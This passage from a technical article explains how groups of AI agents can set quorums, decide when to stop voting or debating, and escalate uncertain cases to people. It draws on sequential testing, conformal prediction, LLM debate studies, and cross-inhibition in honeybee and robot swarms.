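Faults in which machines send false or contradictory messages, called Byzantine faults, are harder to handle. To tolerate f faulty machines, the standard solution needs 3f + 1 machines and a quorum of 2f + 1. With four machines and a quorum of three, any two quorums share at least two members. At most one of those is faulty, so at least one is reliable.

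These formulas depend only on how many machines may fail. The best quorum for the seven code reviewers also depended on how often they were right, how common defects were and how serious each kind of mistake was. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* blurs this distinction by treating its result for α, that agreement among three of five agents worked as well as agreement among all five, as confirmation of the classical rule for crashes. Overlap between quorums does not make an answer more accurate. Three was enough because the models' answers to those problems happened to become reliable at that level of agreement.

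The *EMS* method likewise cites Byzantine fault tolerance as its inspiration, but its quorum of five out of nine is a simple majority. Under the standard formula, nine machines can tolerate two Byzantine faults, but only with a quorum larger than five. The method is a shortcut for majority voting and gives no protection against attacker-controlled agents.

Treating every wrong answer as a Byzantine fault does not solve the problem either. Seven agents could tolerate two such faults. If each agent independently misses 30 percent of defects, more than two will miss a given defect 35 percent of the time, putting the system over its limit. Shared errors would make this worse, since the formula assumes that the number of faulty agents stays below a fixed bound.

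AI groups still need protection against crashes, and the two kinds of quorum can interfere with each other. Suppose the software requires flags from four of seven reviewers, and two reviewers crash. If it still requires four flags, the remaining five reviewers catch only 53 percent of defects, down from 87 percent. If it lowers the requirement to three, they catch 84 percent, with a false alarm rate of 5.8 percent. The designer should therefore set a quorum for each number of working agents, and a minimum number of working agents below which the group calls a human instead of deciding.

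## Deciding when to stop deliberating

A quorum sets how much agreement a group needs, but not how long the group should keep trying to reach it. After each vote or round of debate, the group can act on the leading option, gather more evidence or hand the decision to a person. The best choice depends on how much time and compute another vote would take, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether more agreement would make a mistake less likely.

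### Adding up evidence until it reaches a boundary

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a method for this problem, the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two hypotheses, such as "a restart will fix the payment service" and "undoing the release will fix it". For each new piece of evidence, the software works out how many times likelier that evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second, and adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total. It chooses the restart if the total reaches an upper boundary A, and the release if the total falls to a lower boundary B. The boundaries are

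A = ln((1 − β) / α) and B = ln(β / (1 − α)),

where α is the tolerated chance of choosing the restart when the release is at fault, and β is the tolerated chance of the opposite mistake.

Suppose both fixes are equally likely to be right at the start, and the agents vote one at a time, independently, each with a 70 percent chance of being right. A vote for the restart then adds ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, to the total, and a vote for the release subtracts the same amount. Only the lead matters, so a count of 4–0 is as strong as 10–6. If the team accepts a 5 percent chance of each mistake, the boundaries are 2.94 and −2.94. A lead of three votes gives a total of 2.54 and a lead of four gives 3.39, so the group stops voting when either fix leads by four.

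If the group stops at a lead of k votes, its error rate is 1 / (1 + (7/3)^k), and it needs k × (1 − 2 × error rate) / 0.4 votes on average. The last two columns of the table add the loss from mistakes, measured in votes, to the number of votes used.

| Rule | Error rate | Mean votes | Total cost if an error costs 20 votes | Total cost if an error costs 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 1 | 30.0% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 31.0 |
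| Lead of 2 | 15.5% | 3.4 | 6.6 | 19.0 |
| Lead of 3 | 7.3% | 6.4 | 7.9 | 13.7 |
| Lead of 4 | 3.3% | 9.3 | 10.0 | 12.6 |
| Lead of 5 | 1.4% | 12.1 | 12.4 | 13.6 |
| Majority of seven | 12.6% | 7.0 | 9.5 | 19.6 |

Stopping at a lead of three takes fewer votes on average than a fixed majority of seven and produces just over half as many errors. Ending the majority vote as soon as four agents agree would cut its average to 5.4 votes but leave its error rate at 12.6 percent. The sequential test does better because it uses fewer votes on clear cases and more on close ones. A quarter of decisions need more than seven votes to reach a lead of three.

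But the agents vote one after another, so collecting fewer votes can still take longer, as with the early-stopping rule described earlier. Starting agents in batches is a compromise. With batches of three and a required lead of three votes, 37 percent of decisions finish after the first batch.

Biologists describe individual animals similarly. *Decentralized decision making by an ant colony* (2021) models each ant as accumulating noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. A quorum then turns the ants' choices into a decision by the colony.

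### Pricing delay and error

The best boundary depends on how many votes it is worth taking to avoid an error. A rough estimate is enough, because each boundary is best over a wide range. A lead of two is best if avoiding an error is worth between about 17 and 36 votes, a lead of three between 36 and 73, and a lead of four between 73 and 152. If avoiding an error is worth less than five votes, the group may as well guess.

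In the payment outage, a wrong fix wastes about twenty minutes. If each vote takes a minute, that is as long as 20 votes, and the group should act at a lead of two. If a wrong fix could also damage customer records that take over an hour to restore, the group should wait for a lead of four. The group can act on a smaller lead when a mistake is easier to undo. For example, a team that first tries a fix on one server can act on weaker evidence, because a failure there does little damage.

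Two options can also differ in how hard they are to reverse. Suppose a mistaken restart is as bad as taking 20 extra votes, and a mistaken switch to the backup database is as bad as taking 100, because staff then have to reconcile two sets of payments. The best rule is to restart at a lead of one but switch only at a lead of four, so the group needs more evidence for the step that is harder to reverse. This rule's average loss, including mistakes, is equivalent to 8.7 votes, compared with 10.8 for the best rule that requires the same lead for both options.

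Some contests run long, so the group also needs a cap on the number of votes. With a required lead of three and a cap of 15 votes, about 4 percent of decisions reach the cap. If the software then picks whichever fix is ahead, the overall error rate rises from 7.3 to 8.2 percent. If it calls an engineer instead, the group makes the wrong choice in 7.0 percent of all cases and hands 3.9 percent to the engineer. An insect colony does not have this second option, because it has nobody to pass the decision to.

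All these figures assume independent votes. If every agent gives the same answer on half of all incidents, as in the earlier example of shared errors, the error rate on those incidents stays at 30 percent no matter how large a lead the team requires. In that case, raising the required lead from three to four lowers the overall error rate only from 18.6 to 16.6 percent.

### Stopping when the voters' accuracy is unknown

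Wald's test requires an estimate of how reliable each vote is. Software that samples one model many times often has no such estimate, and the model may give a dozen different answers. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes an earlier rule that uses only the vote counts of the two leading answers. The rule initially treats every value of the leader's true share of those votes, from 0 to 100 percent, as equally likely. Sampling stops once the counts make it sufficiently probable that the share is above one half.

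With a threshold of 95 percent, this rule stops at 4–0, 6–1 or 8–2. The required lead grows with each dissenting vote, whereas in Wald's test it stays the same. A growing lead is reasonable when nobody knows how accurate the voters are, because dissent is a sign that the question is hard.

Checking the count after every vote raises the risk of stopping on a misleading lead that arose by chance. *CITE* (2026) offers a test that limits the risk of declaring the wrong answer the most common one, regardless of when the software stops. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) needs fewer samples because it records the probability the model assigns to each possible answer in each run, which is more informative than the single answer the model gives.

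Strict guarantees require many more samples when two answers are nearly tied. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *BARS* that with two possible answers, the number of samples needed grows at least with the inverse square of the gap between their shares. Halving the gap therefore requires about four times as many samples. Their method has a fixed budget and may refuse to answer if the budget looks too small. Its strict version needs at least 92 samples when the gap is 80 percentage points, 1,600 when it is 40 points and 20,500 when it is 20 points.

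Collecting 20,500 answers to one question would be too expensive, so the tests on language models used a looser version without the guarantee. On questions from GSM8K, it drew 22 percent fewer samples than a fixed vote of eight, but part of that saving came from giving up early, as it left 19 percent of the questions unanswered. On the harder MATH problems, 82.5 percent of the answers it gave were right, but it gave no answer to half of the difficult questions. Even the strict version's guarantee covers only the most common answer, which may be wrong.

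### A sequential test for debates

Wald's test is harder to apply to a debate because the agents read one another's answers. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) gets around this with a judge model that rates, after each round, how closely the agents' positions agree on a scale from 0 to 1. The software then compares how likely that score is in debates that end with a right answer and in debates that end with a wrong one, and adds the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods to a running total. The debate stops when the total reaches either of the boundaries above, 2.94 or −2.94, or after eight rounds.

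In a worked example, a score of 0.85 adds 4.71 and ends the debate at once. A score of 0.20 subtracts 3.93 and ends it with a finding of no consensus, which the software can pass to a stronger model or a person. A score near 0.55 adds almost nothing, so the debate continues.

Morandi tested the rule with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from MMLU.

| Test | Method | Accuracy | Model calls | Seconds |
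|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Single vote of three | 99.0% | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| GSM8K | Five rounds of debate | 99.0% | 15.0 | 42.2 |
| GSM8K | Sequential test | 97.0% | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| MMLU | Single vote of three | 94.4% | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| MMLU | Five rounds of debate | 93.8% | 15.0 | 52.5 |
| MMLU | Sequential test | 94.2% | 32.0 | 116.1 |

On GSM8K, the test ended 98 percent of debates after one round. It used about a quarter as many calls as a five-round debate and lost two points of accuracy. On MMLU, it let 99.5 percent of debates run to the cap and used twice as many calls as the five-round debate.

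The difference comes from the judge's scores. On the GSM8K questions that Morandi used for calibration, debates that ended with a right answer scored 0.85 on average, and those that ended with a wrong one scored 0.38. On MMLU, the averages were 0.93 for right answers and 0.95 for wrong ones. The agents agreed on a multiple-choice option just as readily when it was wrong, so their agreement did not indicate whether the answer was correct, and the running total never moved far from zero.

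None of the differences in accuracy within either test is statistically significant. As Morandi acknowledges, the single vote matched the accuracy of the five-round debate with a fifth of the computation, so the computation saved on GSM8K came from shortening a debate the group did not need. The calibration was more useful because it showed, before the main test, that agreement on MMLU questions would not be a good reason to stop.

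That calibration used only 40 questions per test. At 94 percent accuracy, that gives two or three wrong answers, and at 99 percent probably one or none, so the estimate of what a wrong debate looks like must have rested on very few examples. Scores from successive rounds also tend to be correlated, which the test does not account for. In Morandi's simulations, a fairly strong correlation raised the error rates from under 2 percent to about 7 percent.

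### How often unanimous agents are wrong

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a group settles on a wrong answer when it stops deliberating as soon as its members agree. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debated multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, drawn from eight subjects in MMLU-Pro. The models first answered separately, then discussed each question for three rounds.

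By the end of the discussion, the agents were unanimous on 4,020 of the 4,158 test questions, but they were wrong on 586 of these, or 15 percent. They ended up unanimously wrong on 24 percent of the 1,963 questions on which they disagreed at first, compared with about 5 percent of the 2,195 on which they agreed from the start. Some of this gap arises because disputed questions are harder, but a stopping rule should still treat agreement before discussion as stronger evidence that an answer is correct than agreement after it.

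Stopping each debate as soon as all three agents agreed would usually have ended it within two rounds. For questions settled this way before the final round, the agreed answer was correct 95 percent of the time in mathematics, 83 percent in engineering and only 68 percent in law.

Debate still improved accuracy in some subjects. In engineering, the accuracy of a majority vote rose from 67.6 percent before discussion to 77.9 percent after one round. The second round added 1.7 points and the third 0.4, though each round required three model calls. A team could have stopped after one round and kept most of the benefit, but it would still have needed a way to find the unanimous answers that were wrong.

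### Acting on one answer or escalating several

Wang and colleagues used conformal prediction to decide when to stop deliberating. The method turns a group's probabilities into a set of answers that contains the right one in a chosen share of cases, such as 95 percent. Each agent states a probability for every option, and the software averages them. It then uses past cases with known answers to set the cutoff below which an option is excluded.

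Suppose a team has 99 past incidents. For each one, the software records the average probability that the agents gave to the fix that turned out to be right. To cover 95 percent of cases, it uses the fifth-lowest figure, say 8 percent, as its threshold. In a new incident, the agents give 85 percent to the restart, 10 percent to the release and 5 percent to the database. Two fixes pass the threshold, so the software sends both to an engineer. If the agents had given the restart 93 percent, only the restart would have passed, and the group could have acted. If no fix passes, the software sends the case to a person for a full review.

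After the last round, this method flagged 480 of the 586 questions (81.9 percent) on which the agents were unanimously wrong, by keeping more than one answer. It also flagged 31.9 percent of the questions on which they were unanimously right. About 4 percent of the unanimous answers it did not flag were wrong, compared with 15 percent of all unanimous answers. A person would have to review about 3.3 flagged cases to catch one error, so escalation is worthwhile if avoiding an error is worth more than about 3.3 reviews, assuming that the reviewer finds the right answer.

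The averages hide large differences between subjects.

| Subject | Unanimously wrong | Flagged when wrong | Flagged when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35 | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| Physics | 58 | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Chemistry | 63 | 82.5% | 18.8% |
| Economics | 50 | 62.0% | 26.5% |
| Engineering | 83 | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| Psychology | 68 | 91.2% | 43.3% |
| Health | 67 | 88.1% | 69.3% |
| Law | 162 | 97.5% | 95.9% |

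In physics and chemistry, the method separated wrong answers from right ones fairly well. It flagged almost everything in law, which accounted for a third of all the errors it caught. In mathematics it caught only four of 35 errors, because the agents were nearly as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

Much simpler rules did about as well as the conformal method. Requiring the leading answer to have an average probability of at least 95 percent would have flagged 79.4 percent of the wrong unanimous answers and 26.8 percent of the right ones. Two rules with thresholds tuned on past cases flagged about 80 percent of the wrong ones and 34 to 35 percent of the right ones. The conformal method also gives the reviewer a shortlist and a guarantee about how often it contains the right answer. A shortlist of two fixes would help an engineer, but in law the average shortlist included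 seven of the ten options.

### What the guarantee excludes

The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer at least 95 percent of the time, averaged over many cases. The guarantee does not apply separately to cases where only one answer remains, which matter most to a team that acts on single answers. If half of all cases produce a single answer and all the misses fall among them, up to 10 percent of the group's actions will be wrong. In law, only about 6 percent of cases produced a single answer, so most of those could have been wrong without violating the guarantee. The measured accuracy was 90 percent for those settled before the final round, but the guarantee did not ensure this.

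An average over all cases can also hide poor coverage in one category. A system could cover 97 percent of ordinary outages but only 60 percent of database failures and still meet its target if database failures are rare. A team that cares about database failures needs to calibrate on them separately.

The guarantee holds for a round that the team chooses in advance, but not for the first round in which a single answer remains. The right answer can be eliminated in any round, and a rule that stops at the first single answer stops even if the right one has been eliminated. Wang and colleagues don't claim coverage for this kind of stopping, although it is the kind that saves time. On questions settled before the final round, the rule was right 90 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the subject. Wang and colleagues attribute its advantage over stopping at agreement to the questions it left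 unanswered, since the agents' reasoning was the same under both rules.

The past cases must also resemble the new ones. A new payment provider, a rewritten prompt or a different model can make old calibration data misleading.

Demanding a much stronger guarantee can make the method useless. At 99 percent coverage, the sets grew as the debates went on, and on law questions they ended up with an average of 9.2 of the ten options. Debate had made the agents more confident even when they were wrong, so they sometimes gave the right answer a probability close to zero. To cover those cases, the threshold had to drop so low that almost every option passed.

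### Setting an error budget in advance

Much the same team tried to remove the restriction to a fixed round in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026). The user first sets the maximum share of all cases that may end in a wrong action. After each round, the software finds past debates in which the leading answer had a similar probability and a similar lead over the next answer at that stage. It calculates how often those debates had the right answer, subtracts an allowance for chance and for imperfect similarity, and acts if the result is high enough. Otherwise the debate continues, and if the result is still too low after the last round, the case goes to a person.

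This rule may stop the debate at any round, but its guarantee assumes that past debates with similar figures are similar in accuracy, and that those two figures capture nearly everything in the debate that bears on whether the answer is right. The team can test these assumptions but not prove them.

On the four benchmarks where the method worked as intended, it acted on between 28 and 84 percent of cases and was right on 89 to 97 percent of those. It used only 9 to 12 percent of its error budget. But the budgets were so generous that, on all six benchmarks, the group could have acted on every final answer without exceeding them. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the budget allowed wrong actions in 22 percent of cases, while acting on every final answer would have been wrong in only 5 percent. Simple thresholds tuned to act on the same share of cases came within 1.6 points of the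 method's accuracy.

The budgets are generous partly because such a guarantee needs a lot of data. With the paper's settings, the margin for chance alone is 7.7 percentage points when the software compares a case with 512 past debates. Even if all 512 had ended correctly, the software could certify no more than 92.3 percent accuracy. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 1,200 similar cases with known answers, and few operations teams have that many outages on record.

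### Agreement within one model's reasoning

The same question arises for a single agent, which may write thousands of tokens before it answers. To save tokens, software can interrupt the reasoning at intervals, ask for the current answer and stop when several answers in a row match. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) tested 3,520 versions of this rule on mathematics problems, with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

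The 3,520 rules were judged against three standards set in advance. The most cautious allowed a loss of at most one percentage point of accuracy and required a saving of at least 10 percent of tokens, while the loosest allowed a loss of 3.5 points for a saving of 30 percent. None of the rules met any of the standards. The smallest loss of accuracy for a 10 percent saving was 2.7 points.

On one problem, a model gave the answer 37 at ten successive interruptions before finding the right answer, 46. This was common. In one set of 1,500 runs, the first answer to appear three times in a row was right about half the time, but the final answer was right 91 percent of the time when the same runs continued to the end.

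Requiring more matching answers helped but reduced the savings. A rule that waited for 12 matching answers still saved 32 percent of the tokens, but about one in nine of its stops settled on an answer that the model would later have abandoned. Of these 216 stops, 155 prevented the model from correcting a mistake, 45 kept one wrong answer instead of another, and only 16 preserved a right answer that the model would have lost.

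Early answers were often provisional. When the researchers used two different wordings to request an answer at the same point in the reasoning, the replies differed 54 percent of the time in the first tenth and 16 percent near the end. The model has to answer whenever the software prompts it, so it may give the same placeholder answer many times before it has worked out the problem.

Another rule met all three standards. At natural breaks in the reasoning, it used the model's confidence in a trial answer to decide whether to stop. At its most cautious setting, it saved 28 percent of the tokens and lost 0.3 points of accuracy. Early stopping is therefore possible in this setting, but repetition is a poor signal for it. Twelve answers from one line of reasoning are weaker evidence than twelve independent answers, because each shares nearly all its history with the one before. Agents that reread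 one transcript also share some of their history, so agreement over successive rounds, as in Aegean, is weaker evidence than agreement over the same number of independent rounds would be. The models were small and the problems purely mathematical, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

### Calibrating a stopping rule

A team can measure how well agreement among its agents predicts a correct answer by running them on past cases with known answers. For the payment service, these would be outages whose cause the engineers confirmed, with any text that reveals the cause removed from the logs. The software should store every independent vote, every later answer and the time each took.

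The number of wrong decisions in the calibration set matters more than the total number of debates. Morandi recommends 50 to 100 debates for calibration, but if the group is right 94 percent of the time, 50 debates will include about three mistakes, which is too few to show what mistakes look like. Collecting 30 mistakes would take about 500 debates. A team with fewer debates can add deliberately difficult ones, but the group's error rate on those will be higher than in ordinary use.

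The team should then check whether agreement predicts correctness. Suppose the majority of five agents is right in 96 percent of cases when the vote is 5–0, 85 percent when it is 4–1 and 60 percent when it is 3–2. Waiting for a larger lead would then be worthwhile. If the figures were 88, 87 and 86 percent, no rule based on agreement would help much, and the team would need another signal, such as whether a log entry directly confirms the diagnosis. The team should make this comparison separately for votes before and after discussion, and for each common type of incident.

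To choose a boundary, the team can replay stored votes instead of relying on Wald's formula. It might collect 15 independent votes for each past incident, shuffle their order many times, and record what would have happened if voting had stopped at a lead of one, two, three and so on. The stored votes already include any mistakes the agents share. The team can then multiply the observed errors by their cost and add the cost of the votes to produce a table like the one at the start of this section for its own agents. It should choose the boundary on one half of the cases and measure the error rate on the other half, because the boundary that does best on the cases used to select it usually does so partly by chance.

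The same replay can help set the cap. If hardly any decisions still open after nine votes reach the boundary by 15, the extra six votes mostly delay the call to an engineer. A time limit is also useful, because one stalled agent can hold up a decision long before it reaches the cap.

Escalation can go through steps that use fewer resources before it reaches a person. In the method that Yoa and colleagues tested, an uncertain agent first asks one peer to challenge its answer, then asks another to help improve it, and finally consults an expert agent, stopping as soon as it is confident enough. How much each step helps depends on whether the next agent has new knowledge or information. If all the agents are copies of one model reading the same log, a person or a new measurement is likely to add more than another copy.

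The person who takes over needs the remaining options, the evidence for each and the original votes, including those of agents that later changed their votes. The team also has to estimate how many cases reviewers will receive. In Wang and colleagues' test, the conformal method would have sent a reviewer about 39 percent of the answers even when the agents were unanimous. A reviewer who receives that many requests may start approving them without checking.

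Morandi advises recalibrating when the share of debates that reach consensus shifts by more than five percentage points, and reviewing a sample of the debates that hit the cap. It is at least as important to review a sample of the cases on which the group acted, because agents that confidently agree on a wrong answer never reach the cap. Early-warning monitors may catch some of these mistakes while the system is running. The software also needs a default action for when nobody answers the call. For the payment service, it could try the most easily reversed fix on a single server and keep calling.

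## Breaking deadlocks with cross-inhibition

A group is deadlocked when support stays divided and no option reaches the quorum. A cap on voting ends a deadlock by handing the decision to a person, but a honeybee swarm split between two sites has to resolve it by itself. Scout bees have a signal that seems to prevent deadlock, and models of that signal suggest when a group should break a tie and when it should wait. AI agents could use a similar rule, although software can also settle a tie by drawing lots.

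### Who stops whom in a swarm

A scout gives a stop signal by butting her head against a dancing bee and vibrating for about a fifth of a second. Biologists already knew the signal from foraging, where it reduces recruitment to dangerous food sources. In a 2012 study, Thomas Seeley and colleagues examined how scouts use it while a swarm chooses a home. They recorded 40 dancers up close, 23 of which received a total of 109 stop signals. These bees kept dancing for 36 seconds on average after the first signal, so the signals probably have to accumulate before a bee stops. Afterwards, 17 of the 23 walked about on the cluster.

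For the main experiment, the researchers took two swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural nest cavities and offered each swarm two identical boxes. They painted scouts pink at one box and yellow at the other, then recorded which scouts signalled to which dancers. While the swarms were still choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts that had visited the other box and 24 from scouts that had visited the same box. This is cross-inhibition, in which supporters of one option make supporters of a rival option uncommitted.

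The pattern changed once a quorum had formed and the piping began. Dancers then received 185 signals from the other box's scouts and 210 from their own, roughly in proportion to the number of scouts marked with each colour. The researchers think this general halt to dancing helps keep the scouts on the cluster, ready to leave with the swarm.

Two further swarms had only one box. Before piping began, 26 percent of their dancers received stop signals, compared with 66 percent in the swarms with two boxes. Competition between sites therefore seems to prompt most of the early signalling. After piping began, most dancers received stop signals in both conditions.

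The experiment involved few swarms and did not establish how a scout recognises a dancer for the rival site. It also didn't show what would happen without the signals. Removing them would have been the ideal test but was nearly impossible, according to Scientific American, so Seeley and colleagues used a mathematical model. There is direct evidence that scouts target their rivals, but the evidence that this breaks deadlocks comes from the model.

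### How inhibition lets a lead grow

Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, analysed this model in detail. It divides the scouts into those committed to site A, those committed to site B and those that are uncommitted. If x_A, x_B and x_U are their shares of all scouts, then

dx_A/dt = γ_A x_U − α_A x_A + ρ_A x_U x_A − σ x_A x_B

dx_B/dt = γ_B x_U − α_B x_B + ρ_B x_U x_B − σ x_A x_B

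x_U = 1 − x_A − x_B.

The left side of the first equation is the rate at which support for A changes. On the right, uncommitted scouts discover A by themselves at rate γ_A, and A's supporters abandon it at rate α_A. They recruit uncommitted scouts at rate ρ_A, and this term multiplies the two groups' shares because a supporter must meet an uncommitted scout to recruit it. In the last term, B's supporters make A's supporters uncommitted by stop-signalling at rate σ.

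A better site attracts scouts faster and keeps them longer. In the model, a site of value v has discovery and recruitment rates of v and an abandonment rate of 1/v. The signalling rate σ doesn't depend on v.

Suppose that the two sites are equally good. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

d(x_A − x_B)/dt = (x_A − x_B) × (v x_U − 1/v).

The inhibition terms cancel because each side loses the same number of scouts to the other's signals. A small lead grows only if supporters recruit faster than they give up. This happens when v x_U is greater than 1/v, so the uncommitted share x_U must be above 1/v². Stop signals help by returning scouts to the uncommitted pool, from which the larger side recruits more.

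The deadlock breaks at the value of σ that keeps exactly 1/v² of the scouts uncommitted while the rest are evenly split. Each site then has a share of x = (v² − 1)/(2v²). Recruitment and abandonment balance at this point, so discovery must balance inhibition:

v × 1/v² = σx², or 1/v = σ(v² − 1)²/(4v⁴).

Solving for σ gives the threshold

σ* = 4v³/(v² − 1)².

The stop-signalling threshold is 3.56 for two sites of value 2 and 0.87 for two sites of value 5. Below the threshold, the swarm returns to an even split after any small disturbance. Above it, a small lead for either site grows, and chance decides which site ends up ahead. If v, the value of each site, is 1 or less, no amount of stop-signalling can break the tie.

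Even above the threshold, the leading site may not reach the quorum. The equations imply that the uncommitted share settles at 1/v² and the product of the two sites' shares settles at 1/(σv). Together, these two values determine how far ahead the leader ends up.

| Stop-signalling rate σ | Final support, two sites of value 2 | Final support, two sites of value 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% and 44% | 49% and 49% |
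| 2 | 41% and 41% | 84% and 12% |
| 4 | 50% and 25% | 90% and 6% |
| 10 | 68% and 7% | 94% and 2% |

If the quorum were 60 percent of the scouts, an inhibition rate of 4 would settle the choice between the good sites but not between the poor ones. A designer who copies this mechanism therefore has to set the quorum and the strength of inhibition together.

### Waiting when the options are poor

At a signalling rate of 2, the swarm in the table chooses between two good sites but stays undecided between two poor ones. Supporters of a poor site recruit slowly and abandon it quickly, so a lead can grow only if more than a quarter of the scouts are uncommitted. For sites of value 5, just over 4 percent is enough.

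Pais and colleagues call this value sensitivity, because the decision depends on how good the options are as well as on the difference between them. It can be useful to a swarm, because further delay gains little when both cavities are good, whereas a better one may still turn up when both are poor. In the example with σ = 2, about 19 percent of the scouts remain free to look for it. In one simulation, the swarm stayed split between two poor sites until its scouts found a better third site, which it then chose.

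A swarm cannot wait indefinitely, since its bees live on the honey they carried from the old nest. Pais and colleagues suggest that the swarm could raise its rate of stop-signalling over time. Once the rate passed 3.56, the swarm would settle on one of two sites that both have value 2. This strategy worked in a simulation, which does not show whether real swarms use it.

When one site is better, inhibition past a certain strength makes a majority for the worse site stable too, so chance events early on can decide the outcome. Stronger inhibition also increases the difference in value the swarm needs to pick the better site reliably. The required difference grows roughly in proportion to the average value of the sites, much as people need a larger difference to tell two heavy weights apart than two light ones.

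Value sensitivity suits choices in which several options would work. A colony loses little by moving into the second-best of two good cavities. In the payment outage, however, only one fix may work. If two well-supported diagnoses contradict each other, picking one at random would be wrong at least half the time. A team could more safely use the bees' rule to choose between two backup providers that both meet its requirements.

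### Three or more equal options

The model so far covers only two options. Reina, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees*, proved that with three equally good sites and the same rates, no amount of inhibition breaks the deadlock. With two sites, each side loses the same number of scouts to the other. With three, supporters of site C also inhibit supporters of A and B, and the larger of those two groups loses more scouts to C, which cancels any lead it had.

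Their remedy is to strengthen recruitment along with inhibition. Both now occur at rate hv, while discovery occurs at rate kv and abandonment at rate k/v. The ratio r = h/k measures how much scouts influence one another relative to how often they act alone. For N equal options of value v, there are two thresholds:

r₁ = N − 2 + 1/v² + 2√(2N − 3)/v

r₂ = N² − 3N + 2 + 1/v² + ((N − 1)/v) × √(4 + v²(N − 2)²).

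The group always stays deadlocked below r₁ and always settles on one option above r₂. Between these thresholds, it settles on one only if chance has already given that option a large enough lead. The table shows both thresholds for options of value 5.

| Equal options | Always deadlocked below | Always decided above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 4.19 |
| 4 | 2.93 | 12.16 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 24.15 |

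The signalling strength needed to guarantee a decision grows roughly with the square of the number of options. Signalling that strong can be harmful if one option is better than the rest. When the best of three sites had a value of 5 and the others half that, weak signalling always led to the best site, while strong signalling could lock the swarm into one of the others. When the others were 90 percent as good, weak signalling favoured the best site but left it with less than half the scouts.

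Reina and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a low ratio and raising it gradually, so that the best option can build a lead before competition intensifies. But when the other two sites were 97 percent as good as the best, no ratio made the best site the only possible outcome, though a mistake would then matter little. A designer of AI groups could avoid much of the problem by eliminating weak candidates first and applying inhibition only to the last two.

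### When mutual inhibition acts as a sequential test

Mutual inhibition can also approximate Wald's sequential test, described earlier. Consider two populations of neurons or bees, with activity y_A and y_B. They receive evidence at rates I_A and I_B, their activity decays at rate k, and each suppresses the other at rate w. Leaving out random noise, the difference between them changes at the rate

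d(y_A − y_B)/dt = (I_A − I_B) + (w − k)(y_A − y_B).

If inhibition exactly balances decay (w = k), the second term disappears and the difference adds up the evidence, as in Wald's test. If decay is stronger, early evidence gradually loses its influence. If inhibition is stronger, an early lead reinforces itself and later evidence counts for less. Both rates must also be high enough for total activity to settle quickly. Otherwise, one population could reach its threshold because both are active, even if it is not well ahead.

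According to Pais and colleagues, Marshall and colleagues found in 2009 that a model of nest choice could reproduce this optimal behaviour. In that model, scouts convert their rivals directly instead of making them uncommitted. The 2012 analysis showed that this rule, though best for weighing evidence, can be poor at breaking ties, because even slight decay in the scouts' commitment leaves the swarm permanently split between equal sites.

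The stop-signal model avoids this deadlock, but Pais and colleagues found that it was not statistically optimal at the settings they studied. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that agents weigh evidence well just because they inhibit one another. Software that can collect every vote can calculate the lead directly instead of approximating the test.

### What robot swarms gain and lose

The closest engineering tests of cross-inhibition have been in robot swarms. Researchers usually compare it with the voter model, in which a robot that hears a different opinion adopts it immediately. Under cross-inhibition, the robot instead becomes uncommitted and adopts the next opinion it hears.

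Suppose 60 robots support option A and 40 support an equally good option B. When supporters of A and B meet, each side is equally likely to lose a supporter. If ten robots on each side switch directly to the other option, the count stays at 60 to 40. If ten on each side become uncommitted instead, 50 and 30 supporters remain. The 20 uncommitted robots then join the two sides in that proportion on average, which brings the count to 62.5 and 37.5 and widens the larger side's lead.

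This pull towards a majority helps when some members never change their opinions. Reina, Zakir and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities* with 100 small robots. Twenty of these were stubborn, meaning they ignored all messages and broadcast a fixed opinion, with half favouring each of two equal options. The other 80 failed to agree within an hour under the voter model, but quickly formed a lasting majority under cross-inhibition. Agreement was unstable with as few as four stubborn robots under the voter model, and became unstable under cross-inhibition in a test with 30. For very large groups, the equations predict that a majority can last if stubborn members make up less than 40 percent of the group.

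The stability of cross-inhibition can make a group less accurate when the options differ in quality. In the weighted voter model, robots still switch directly between options but broadcast better ones more often. Reina and colleagues found that this model chose the better option more reliably than cross-inhibition. In simulations that began with a consensus for the worse option, the weighted voter model could quickly reverse the mistake, while cross-inhibition often kept the worse option when the two were similar in quality and there were few stubborn members. Reina and colleagues defend cross-inhibition because a group may gain more from a firm choice of a good option than from a weak majority for the best one.

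*Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to stubborn robots, corrupted messages and robots that occasionally form an opinion from what they see around them. These influences could favour either option. It combined equations and simulations with 24 runs of 50 physical robots choosing between red and blue floor tiles.

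When the worse option was 92 percent as good as the better one, direct switching produced a stable majority only if influences from outside the exchange drove no more than about 5 percent of opinion changes. Cross-inhibition still produced one when that share was as high as about 40 percent, if contrary outside information also made a robot uncommitted. If the robot instead switched directly on seeing that information, the limit was about 17 percent. The uncommitted step thus seems useful even when an agent has found the contrary evidence by itself.

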